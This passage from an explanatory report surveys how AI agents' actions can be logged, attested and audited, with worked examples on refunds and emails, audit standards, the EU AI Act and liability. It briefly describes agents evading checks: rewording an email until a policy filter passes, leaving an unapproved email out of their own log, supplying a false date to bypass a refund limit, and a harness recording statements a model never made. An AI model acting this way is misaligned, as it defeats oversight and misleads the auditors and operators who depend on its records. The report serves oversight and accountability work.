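5. The owner finds the receipt by searching for a hash of the token, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

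The receipt contains only a hash of the request, so the owner needs a separate copy of the request to learn the amount. If the retailer's log shows a request for $25 but the agent asked for $250, the hash of the logged request won't match the one in the receipt.

Sello protects an agent's owner from the company that runs the agent, so it would suit a retailer that rents its agent from a vendor. It fits less well when an auditor distrusts the retailer, because the retailer holds the only key that can decrypt the receipts. An auditor who has the agent's token could still look up its receipts and ask the retailer to explain each one. Figuera suggests encrypting receipts for a regulator as well as the owner, but hasn't built this.

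The public log might also return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and each of the ten would pass every check. If the agent uses a service that doesn't issue receipts, there will be no receipts to find. This is currently a serious weakness, since Figuera reported in May 2026 that no services had adopted Sello. Creating a receipt takes only about 0.45 milliseconds, but services have little reason to issue them unless a law or a customer requires it.

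*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) instead proposes collecting signed evidence before an agent acts. In one example, an agent wants to release new software. It asks a central service, the hub, for permission and receives a random identifier for that release. The agent then takes the identifier to three other services: one runs the tests, one tracks code reviews and one scans for security flaws. Each signs a statement of its findings that includes the identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks the signatures, rejects statements that have expired or were made for another release, and applies a fixed rule. The rule might require passing tests, at least two reviewers' approvals and no serious security flaws. The hub then logs its decision with the signed statements, so that anyone with the services' public keys can check it later.

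For a large refund, the retailer could require its order system to sign the purchase date and the courier to sign a damage report. The model could then no longer bypass the 90-day limit by supplying a false date. But if a courier signs every damage report without looking at the parcel, the signatures will still be valid and the refunds will go through. The signed statements expire because facts can change between the signature and the action. Salfeld-Nebgen offers a working prototype but no measurements, and he expects the overhead to be too high for routine actions, so the retailer would probably reserve this method for its largest refunds.

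### Attesting the enforcement software

The log entry "denied under rule version 12" is useful only if the software that wrote it applied that rule. The retailer could show the auditor the approved gateway software but run a modified copy. Hardware attestation addresses this problem by having a processor hash the software as it starts and sign the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. Security engineers call this hash a measurement.

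*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips that protect their memory from the cloud company that owns the hardware. Several agents share one protected virtual machine. Software outside the agents checks each tool call against a policy and records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

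Omega takes measurements in stages, so that it doesn't have to repeat the slow ones for every task:

| Stage | What Omega measures | Time in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the platform | The monitoring software, firmware, operating system and agent manager, and the graphics chip's identity and firmware | 8.3 seconds |
| First use of an agent | The language model, the agent's code and the policy supplied with it | 15.6 seconds for the model, 1.6 for the agent |
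| Each task | The user's input, the user's own policy and the result | About 0.2 seconds for the input and result |

When a user first connects, she sends a random number. The processor returns a signed report that contains this number, a measurement of the machine's starting state, and hashes of the graphics chip's report and an encryption key. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report, and the key lets her send requests that only this machine can read. After each task, she receives another report that links the result to the model, the agent's code, both policies and her input. Bodea and colleagues used automated proof software to verify that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works correctly.

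In tests on web-browsing tasks, each turn took on average 7% longer with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter way to separate programs. These figures exclude the time spent on measurements. The prototype also lacked one of the design's main isolation layers, which the researchers estimate would add less than 0.1% to the running time, and they ran it without the measured startup process. The tests therefore give a fair idea of the speed, but don't show that the complete system works securely. Omega also isn't designed to resist physical attacks on the chips, or attacks that infer secrets from details such as timing.

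Even a complete version would prove only which software and policy ran, not that they were sound. The hash of an agent's definition has the same limitation. If the retailer sets the refund limit to $1,000 by mistake, Omega will enforce that limit and issue a valid report. Logging code can be faulty too. SWE-agent's public release dropped tool calls, so attestation would have confirmed that the genuine software was running while the records stayed incomplete.

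Attestation also applies only to the machine that provides it. A second copy of the agent, running elsewhere without Omega, could issue refunds that never appear in Omega's log. To prevent this, the payment provider could accept requests only from software that has passed attestation.

### Proving a result without showing the data

Sometimes an auditor needs to check a calculation but shouldn't see the data behind it. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

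Salfeld-Nebgen suggests using one when a medical agent calculates a dose. Suppose the approved program calculates the dose from a child's weight, age and kidney test results. The agent runs the program and submits the answer, 300 milligrams, with a proof that the program with the registered hash produced it. The hub can check the proof without seeing the child's details. The dose reveals a little about them, but many combinations could produce 300 milligrams. The proof doesn't establish that the details were correct, so the hospital's records system would have to sign them separately.

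The retailer might want to show that a supervisor approved every refund above $100 last month, without revealing its customers' records. It would publish the root of its Merkle tree, then prove that it holds records that produce this root and that every refund above $100 among them carries a supervisor's valid signature. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave proofs of this kind to future work. Creating one generally takes far more computing than checking the records directly, so such a proof is worth considering only if the auditor can't be allowed to see the records.

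The proof also wouldn't cover a refund that never entered the log. The payment provider could help by signing a statement of the month's total refunds, and the retailer could then also prove that its hidden records add up to that amount.

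## Testing claims about agents against records

Suppose the retailer states that a supervisor approved every refund above $100 in March. An auditor has the agent's log, the authorisation server's list of grants and the payment provider's list of refunds. She still has to work out whether these records confirm the statement, and what to report if some are missing.

Two papers from overlapping teams, led by researchers at the University of Southern California, address this problem. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, April 2026) describes the evidence an agent system needs to leave behind. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (October) describes how to test a particular statement against that evidence.

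### What an audit has to establish

Nian and colleagues argue that a defensible verdict on an agent's action has five parts, and they propose ways to measure whether the evidence can supply each one. The table gives one measure for each part, with invented figures for the retailer's 2,000 refunds above $100.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | Measure | Retailer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | The log has 1,990 of the 2,000 refunds, or 99.5% |
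| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of a task's phases that appear in the record | For the torn coat, the log has the request, approval and payment but not the first refusal, so 75% |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of policies that the record is sufficient to decide | The log settles the $100 and 90-day rules but not the rule about other customers' data, so 67% |
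| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them | 1,600 refunds lead back through every agent to a person, or 80% |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | A scale from 0 to 3: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed | The log is hash-chained but unsigned, so level 2 |

Context matters because the same final action can have very different histories. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the final email, a reviewer can't tell whether this happened, the email passed on the first attempt, or the agent kept rewording it until a version got through.

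A high score for action recoverability can also mislead, because the log might list all 2,000 refunds without their amounts, as it would under OpenTelemetry's default settings. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule needs a field that none of the relevant records contain, nobody can tell from those records whether the rule was followed, however many events they hold. The retailer can therefore list the fields each rule needs and check before launch that the log has them.

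The measures are harder to use in a real audit than in an experiment. To calculate 99.5%, the auditor must know that there were 2,000 refunds. She can't get that number from an incomplete log, so she needs a count from another source, such as the payment provider. The integrity scale also doesn't cover who holds the signing key, so a log that the retailer signs with its own key reaches the top level.

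Under the paper's formal definition, a run is auditable if every score meets a threshold the company has chosen. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on choosing thresholds, so two companies could keep very different records and both call their agents auditable. Their other proposal, an "Auditability Card", may be more useful to a buyer. Developers would use it to disclose what they record under each dimension and what happens when logs are missing.

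### Evidence from the authors' own tools

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three studies of tools that members of the team built. None is a complete audit of a working system.

One argument that current agents are poorly prepared for audits relies on a scan of six well-known open-source projects, including SWE-agent. The scanner, which reads an agent's code and configuration without running it, reported 617 security findings. It rated 44% of them critical, and 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The reasoning is that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan didn't measure the records themselves.

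Many of the findings may also be false alarms. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), which describes the scanner, reports that it found 40 of 42 known flaws in the developers' own test set, with 6 false alarms. But when Nian and colleagues scanned the personal agent OpenClaw, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probably false. In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the scanner with their own competing tool and could confirm none of the scanner's findings in the agent platform Langflow and only three in aider. The 617 findings are therefore best read as leads to investigate.

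The second study, *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), addresses the objection that checking and recording every action would be too slow. It describes software that intercepts a tool call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The software keeps a signed, hash-chained record of each decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers assembled and raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls.

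These results are good evidence that a check can be fast, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The breakdown of the 8.3 milliseconds doesn't include signing or storing the record, which probably adds little time, given how quickly Bindschaedler and colleagues' system logged events. Human review takes far longer. AEGIS also can't intercept calls that an agent makes outside the software it monitors.

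In the third study, *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) examine whether an auditor can still assign responsibility when the logs are gone. They give each agent a secret key that slightly changes how likely its model is to choose each word, which leaves a faint statistical pattern in the agent's writing. An auditor who has all the keys measures how well each one fits successive stretches of text, and infers a change of author where the best-fitting key changes.

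With four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right one. Finding which agent caused a failure was much harder. When the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, a model using the method identified the responsible agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 33% to 54% with intact transcripts. With no names and no recovery method, the model identified the agent in 0% to 4.2% of cases. Comparing the method with this last result exaggerates its benefit, because a model can hardly name the right agent when the transcript contains no names.

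An auditor who relied on the recovered names would still blame the wrong agent about three times in four. The method also requires honest agents set up in advance. It identifies who wrote a passage of text, so it couldn't show which of the retailer's agents had sent a $250 request to the payment service.

### Making a claim that records can settle

Good records aren't enough if nobody has decided what they should prove. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to log events but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* adapts a rule from professional assurance, in which an accountant checks that there are suitable criteria and obtainable evidence before accepting the work. A claim about an agent is auditable only if someone has fixed four things before reaching a verdict:

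- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the rule for turning those records into a verdict.

"Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so an auditor can't test it however many logs she receives.

If the claim is that every action in scope complied with a policy, the audit can reach one of three verdicts:

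- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the violation is a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every one complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names what is missing.

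If the retailer and the auditor agree on the rule in advance, the retailer can't decide after a bad result that a click in a chat window counts as approval, and the auditor can't add a new requirement.

### "A person approves every external email"

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies this method to an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The records were made up for teaching and no agent was run, so the case illustrates the reasoning but isn't evidence that the method works in practice.

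The firm's statement doesn't specify a period, policy or set of records, so the paper replaces it with a narrower claim: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant from the authorisation server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent, but can approve several documents for one recipient at once.

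Three records would settle the claim: the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the delivery log of a mail gateway that every external email must pass. The case then considers five states of the evidence:

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration contains no record of emails sent |
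| B | For email tx-19, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and a user approved the grant first | This email complied, but the claim still needs every other email matched |
| C | For tx-23, the chat interface logged a user's confirmation and the gateway logged delivery, but a complete grant log has no matching grant | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | For tx-31, the agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable |
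| E | The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account | The fourth email is undecidable |

State C depends on the difference between a confirmation, which is all the chat interface logged, and the grant that P-7 requires. But the employee may well have read the email and meant to send it. If so, a person did approve the email, and tx-23 contradicts the narrower claim but doesn't refute the firm's original sentence. A company that rewrites a public statement for an audit should therefore publish the new wording with the result.

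State C also assumes that the grant log is complete for the whole period in which tx-23 could have been approved. That period could start well before the email, because P-7 lets people approve documents in advance. If the hour lost in State D came before tx-23, it might have contained the missing grant, and tx-23 would be undecidable too.

In State D, no surviving record contains a grant for tx-31, but someone may still have issued one. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. State E has at least three explanations. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log didn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. If the gateway recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether a person had sent the fourth.

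Even without tx-23, the March claim would still be unsupported. The auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant, and she could not do that for the two undecidable emails.

### Why an agent's own log can't support a claim

The paper proves that this difficulty is unavoidable when the agent and the team that runs it write all the records. In one possible version of March, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants, and logs them. In another, it also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The claim is true in the first version and false in the second, but the log is the same in both.

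R(h) denotes the records that the auditor reads after history h, and V denotes her rule for reaching a verdict from them. If a claim is true of h₁ and false of h₂, but R(h₁) = R(h₂), then V(R(h₁)) = V(R(h₂)), so she must give both histories the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for h₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong for h₁, so only "undecidable" is wrong for neither.

Signing the log or adding a hash chain doesn't help distinguish the two histories, because the agent would sign the same two entries in both. Approvals have the same problem. If only the agent's team records them, a month's records can be identical whether people approved every email or the team invented one of the approvals.

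An independent gateway changes the result because it logs email *c*. If the grant log is complete and contains no grant for *c*, the auditor can conclude that the claim is false.

Refuting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting one. To refute the March claim, the auditor needs one authentic email from the agent and a complete grant log, even if many other records are missing. To support it, she needs evidence that would reveal any violation, which in practice means a record that no email can bypass. Even that may not be enough, since the paper proves only that such evidence is necessary. If a retailer has 1,999 properly approved refunds and one lost record, a claim about all 2,000 can't be rated "supported".

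The proofs depend on a simplified model of who might be dishonest:

- The independent writer accurately records everything that passes through it, and the agent's team can't alter its records.
- The agent's team may leave actions out of its log but never records an action that didn't happen.
- When a signed-in account approves something, the account's owner gave the approval.

The most important assumption is that the writer of the records is honest and independent. In the email case, other teams at the same firm run the authorisation server and the mail gateway, so an auditor who distrusts the whole firm can't rely on that assumption.

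The other assumptions can fail as well. Dai and colleagues got a coding agent's harness to record statements the model never made, so a log can contain false entries as well as gaps. If a supervisor leaves her laptop unlocked, someone else could approve a request she has never seen, and the server would record the approval as hers.

*Auditable Claims* doesn't test its method. It suggests doing so by planting known violations in a full set of records, deleting some fields and logs, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

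### Sampling and materiality

An accountant might object that professional audits don't require this much certainty. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), requires an auditor who gives "reasonable assurance" to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level". The auditor considers whether the information is free from material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions serious enough to matter to the people who rely on it. If she can't obtain enough evidence and a qualified conclusion would be insufficient, she must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw from the audit. *Auditable Claims* borrows from this standard but omits sampling and materiality.

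To use sampling, the retailer would have to change its claim. It might claim that supervisors approved at least 99% of March's refunds above $100. *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)*, the audit sampling standard from the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), calls the remaining 1% the tolerable rate of deviation. If 1% of these refunds lacked approval, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of including none of them. Finding no unapproved refunds in such a sample would therefore be reasonable evidence for the new claim, but not for a claim about every refund, because several unapproved ones could easily remain among the other 1,700.

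An auditor who samples still needs an independent record. The FRC standard requires evidence that a set of items is complete before she draws a sample from it. If she picks 300 refunds from the agent's log, she can't pick one that the agent left out. She should instead pick them from the payment provider's list and look for the matching approvals.

The standard is stricter about lost records than *Auditable Claims* is. If the auditor can't test an item because its documents are lost, and no suitable alternative test exists, she must count it as a deviation, so tx-31 would count against the firm. This is a sensible way to judge whether a control works reliably, although it doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule. It also removes an incentive to lose damaging logs. Under the three verdicts, a company that loses such a log can turn "contradicted" into "undecidable", and the only penalty is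 a separate finding about poor record-keeping.

Agents' errors may also cluster, which makes a clean sample less reassuring than it looks. A faulty update might let through 15 unapproved refunds in one afternoon. A random sample of 300 of the month's 2,000 refunds would miss all of them about 9% of the time. If the sample includes one, the standard requires the auditor to investigate the cause and suggests testing every item that shares a feature with the error, such as the date.

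Materiality is harder than sampling to apply to agents. One unapproved refund of $101 makes no difference to the retailer's accounts. One email that discloses a customer's illness to her neighbour could seriously harm her, even if the agent's other 9,999 emails that month were fine. The retailer and the auditor would have to decide in advance which violations matter individually and which matter only in large numbers. A tolerable rate makes sense for small refunds but not for disclosures like this one.

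The retailer may not need sampling for rules that software can check. A program can match all 2,000 refunds to their grants, provided both sets of records exist. The auditor could save her sample for questions that need a person, such as checking whether the photographs for 50 approved refunds show damaged coats.

### What an audit can't settle

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists six claims that companies commonly make, with the evidence each one needs and what would remain uncertain even with that evidence:

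| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Records from the run match the documented versions of the model, tools and controls | Whether documentation of the model covers the controls around it |
| Every external action is logged | The agent's log matches an independent record in both directions | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
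| A person approves every external transmission | A valid grant covers the details of each one | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy version in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Compliance with rules that depend on meaning, such as not identifying a customer |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | A checkpoint held by someone else, and an independent record | Events that no second record covers; tampering may be detectable but is never impossible |
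| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | Named versions, separate results for each data source, and a comparison with a trivial method | Whether the result applies to a new deployment |

The last claim shows that a respectable test score can mean very little to a buyer who has no baseline to compare it with. The paper reports results from its own benchmark, which tests methods for spotting agents with more permissions than they need. A set of five rules scored 0.654 out of 1 across 1,187 configurations. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601, and did slightly better than the rules on two of the six data sources.

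The audit also doesn't cover the policies themselves. In the email case, P-7 requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment, but it doesn't restrict who can receive confidential documents. An employee could therefore approve a disastrous disclosure and still comply with the policy.

The approver's understanding is similarly hard to establish. The authorisation server records when somebody approved tx-19, but not whether they opened the attachment. Even a written reason may not help. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) studied 25 statements that online platforms published to explain why they restricted content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the results, so the figure is only a rough indication.

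Brandes also tested what automatic checks can detect in records of decisions. He made 164 faulty copies of three invented records. A format check caught every copy that lacked a required field but none of the others. It accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and its limits were all blank. More complex checks could catch some of these faults, but a false record that is consistent and complete would pass them all. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their timing and content.

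Finally, a verdict doesn't determine who should answer for a violation. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, but they define accountability as being able to determine compliance and assign responsibility. Brandes quotes a definition by Bovens that also includes someone who can question and judge the person responsible, and the possibility of consequences. These parts of accountability can occur separately. A firm might prove that tx-23 broke its policy and then do nothing. A court might also order a retailer to compensate a customer without learning which of the retailer's agents leaked her address.

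## Legal duties and responsibility

Even if an auditor concludes that an agent broke a rule, nobody is responsible for it unless a law or contract makes them responsible. The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties on logging and human oversight, but most apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, which probably don't include the retailer's refunds. The main duties don't start until December 2027. Older laws on contracts, consumer rights and data protection already apply to the retailer's agent.

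### When an agent counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be high-risk. It can be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment, as some medical devices do. It can also have a purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or choosing whom to hire. An assistant that recommends whether to approve personal loans would normally qualify under Annex III, which does not list handling complaints about coats.

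The EU AI Act places most duties on the provider. This is the company that develops a system or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A deployer is a company that uses a system under its own authority. A retailer that builds and uses its own agent is both. The Act also covers a company outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

Classification depends on the purpose the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and advertising. If a vendor promotes an agent for almost any office task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the agent as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't change the classification if the vendor's own examples promoted them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, so adding a human reviewer doesn't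 take a system out of the category. The firm also reports that agentic systems are assessed as a whole under the draft, so a bank presumably couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a loan decision among three agents.

An agent can become high-risk after launch if its purpose changes. If the retailer buys a customer-service agent and later uses it to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the retailer could take on the provider's duties. The retailer therefore has a legal reason to keep the purpose stated in its registry up to date.

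The guidelines are a draft and won't be binding even when the Commission adopts them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Duties on providers and deployers

The Commission publishes the Act article by article. The table lists who bears each duty for a high-risk system and what an outsider still couldn't determine even if everyone complied.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer | What remains unverified |
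|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Build a system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None under this article | Whether the log is complete and unaltered |
| Human oversight (Article 14 and Article 26) | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so | Whether the reviewer examined a particular case |
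| Log retention (Article 19 and Article 26) | Keep logs under its control for at least six months | The same | Events that nobody logged |
| Monitoring (Article 72 and Article 26) | Collect and analyse data on performance and compliance | Monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a risk covered by the Act | Violations that the data doesn't reveal |
| Incident reporting (Article 73 and Article 26) | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Immediately inform the provider first, then the authorities | Incidents that the company missed or concealed |

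Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but does not specify most of their content. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For a loan assistant, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article does not require a hash chain, an outside checkpoint or a second record from an independent source.

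The retention rule depends on who controls the logs. If a bank rents its loan assistant, the vendor may hold the model's messages while the bank holds the approvals, and an investigator would need both. Logs must be kept for at least six months, and the right period depends on the system's purpose and on other laws, including data protection law.

Article 14 requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Khan's tests of agent frameworks suggest this may be hard to achieve at present. Under the article, designers should also help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The article requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions.

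A provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A mistaken $250 refund would be too small to count as a serious incident, even if the agent were high-risk.

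These limits run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so they may start late for a company that rarely examines its traces. The monitoring duties reduce this problem but don't remove it. After an incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An engineer who wants to correct a faulty prompt immediately should therefore check whether this rule applies.

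### The new dates and the missing standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Many web pages still give August 2026.

The postponement covers the articles on classification, logging, oversight and log retention. The articles on providers' monitoring and incident reports are in a different chapter, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. They don't seem to cover any systems yet, because the rules that make a system high-risk haven't started to apply.

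Systems that reach the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Agents change often, and companies will probably dispute whether a new model or an extra tool counts as a significant change. A registry with a dated hash for each approved agent definition would show when a change happened, but not whether it was significant.

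The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Once the EU officially lists a European standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Two standards matter most for agents' records. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems and circulated as an international draft in 2025. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Following a draft does not create this presumption, so a developer who designs a log now may have to change it later.

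The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

### What six cyber agencies recommend

Security agencies have given more specific advice about agents. CISA (2026), the US cyber defence agency, reports that it released joint guidance on 1 May 2026 with five partners from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The full text is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

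The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The retailer would have to argue that small refunds qualify, even though its agent reads customers' addresses and moves money. Each agent should have only the permissions its task requires, for only as long as it needs them. An agent must not be able to change its own permissions, and a central decision point should check every request. In one scenario, a company checks permissions only at launch, and an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to its purchasing agent, inherits the agent's permissions and approves payments. The log looks legitimate because the payments carry a trusted agent's name.

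The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry, and refusing access to any agent or key not listed there. They also recommend attestation to prove that an agent is running the expected code.

The agencies' advice on logs goes further than Article 12. They recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. They also say several independent monitoring systems should compare agents' reports with system logs. This would help catch an agent or harness that writes false records, but the agencies don't ask for anyone outside the company to hold a copy of the logs.

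People should be able to interrupt a task. An agent should stop when a case is uncertain and refer it to a person. The company should be able to return to an earlier version known to work. System designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

The guidance isn't binding. The agencies describe it as general material that isn't legal advice, and accept no liability for losses by anyone who relies on it. They also don't measure how well the recommended controls work. A company could still write the recommendations into a contract with its vendor, which would make them enforceable between the two.

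### Reports and audits under US state laws

Several US states require reports from companies that develop the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow 72 hours. The regulator depends on the developer to notice an incident and recognise that it must be reported. Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028. How much the auditors can verify will depend on which records they can obtain and who wrote them.

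These laws cover the companies that make frontier models, so a retailer that only uses one has no duty under them to report a bad refund. States can also go to court. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over allegedly inadequate safeguards.

### How records affect a liability claim

Records matter most when someone claims compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Claimants don't have to prove negligence, but they must show that they suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

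This could be difficult if the developer holds all the traces. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence as ordered;
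- the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered;
- the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult for the claimant to prove and she shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

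Suppose a woman buys a personal agent to tidy her computer, and it deletes her family photographs. The directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. If she can show that the photographs existed and that the agent was running when they disappeared, a court might order the developer to produce the trace. If the developer refuses, the court must presume a defect. If the court believes the trace, and it shows that she selected the folder and confirmed its deletion, the developer has a good defence.

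A developer that never kept a trace has nothing to disclose, so the first presumption may not help the claimant. The directive's recitals also treat a product's lack of legally required logging as grounds for presuming a defect. Once the high-risk rules apply, omitting the logging required by Article 12 could therefore weaken a provider's defence. Developers of most agents have no equivalent logging duty because their agents aren't high-risk, but they could still face the presumption for complex products.

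The log retention period is also much shorter than the time allowed for claims. A person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A provider that deletes its logs after six months may comply with the AI Act but have no logs to use in its defence if it is sued two years later.

The directive would rarely help with the retailer's own problems. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses or a breach of privacy alone. If the agent wrongly pays out $250, the retailer has to rely on its contract with the vendor. A customer whose address the agent sent to a stranger could claim under data protection law.

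### Who could answer for a refund

Suppose the retailer pays $250 for a coat that was never torn. Several people and companies may have contributed, and the records needed to show this are in different places:

| Party | What it might have to answer for | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Software that issued the refund while approval was still pending | The harness version, the tool call and the time of the approval |
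| Retailer, as deployer | Switching the gateway to log-only mode, or giving supervisors too little time for reviews | The log of configuration changes, staffing records and the number of waiting requests |
| Payment service, as tool provider | Accepting an expired grant, or paying twice on one grant | The grant's ID and expiry, and the service's own payment record |
| Supervisor | Approving a claim she knew was false, or ignoring evidence in front of her | The grant, the photograph she saw and the time she took |

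The table lists possible grounds for responsibility, but the legal result would depend on the contracts and the country. It leaves out the agent because an agent can't be sued or pay compensation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for incorrect refund advice from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, so a retailer is unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming its agent.

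The retailer will usually also be liable to customers for its supervisor's mistakes, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work. It may then discipline her or try to recover its loss from the vendor. A contract that promises only "human approval" would leave the retailer and vendor arguing about whether a click in a chat window was enough. A better contract would name the approval record that the software must check before paying, and give the retailer a right to the vendor's logs.

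The AI Act requires something similar for high-risk systems. Under Article 25, the provider and the suppliers of tools built into the system must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 regulation lets authorities fine breaches of this duty. This should make it harder for a tool supplier to withhold information that the provider needs, although it doesn't settle who pays for a mistake.

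### The person who clicked "approve"

Enforcement logs probably make responsibility clearer. The six agencies describe a case in which several agents together approve a wrong payment, and scattered logs make it hard to find which component or design choice caused the error. In the retailer's case, an investigator with linked records could see that the supervisor had rejected the refund and an engineer had then disabled the check. Without those records, the retailer might blame the supervisor simply because refunds were her job.

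Logs make some decisions much more visible than others. They record who approved a request and when. The decision to give each supervisor hundreds of requests a week may be recorded only in a manager's spreadsheet, and the decision to leave photographs off the approval screen may not be written down anywhere. If a supervisor then approves a false claim after 20 seconds, the log will accurately identify her as the approver, and she may be blamed even though she had no realistic chance of spotting the fraud.

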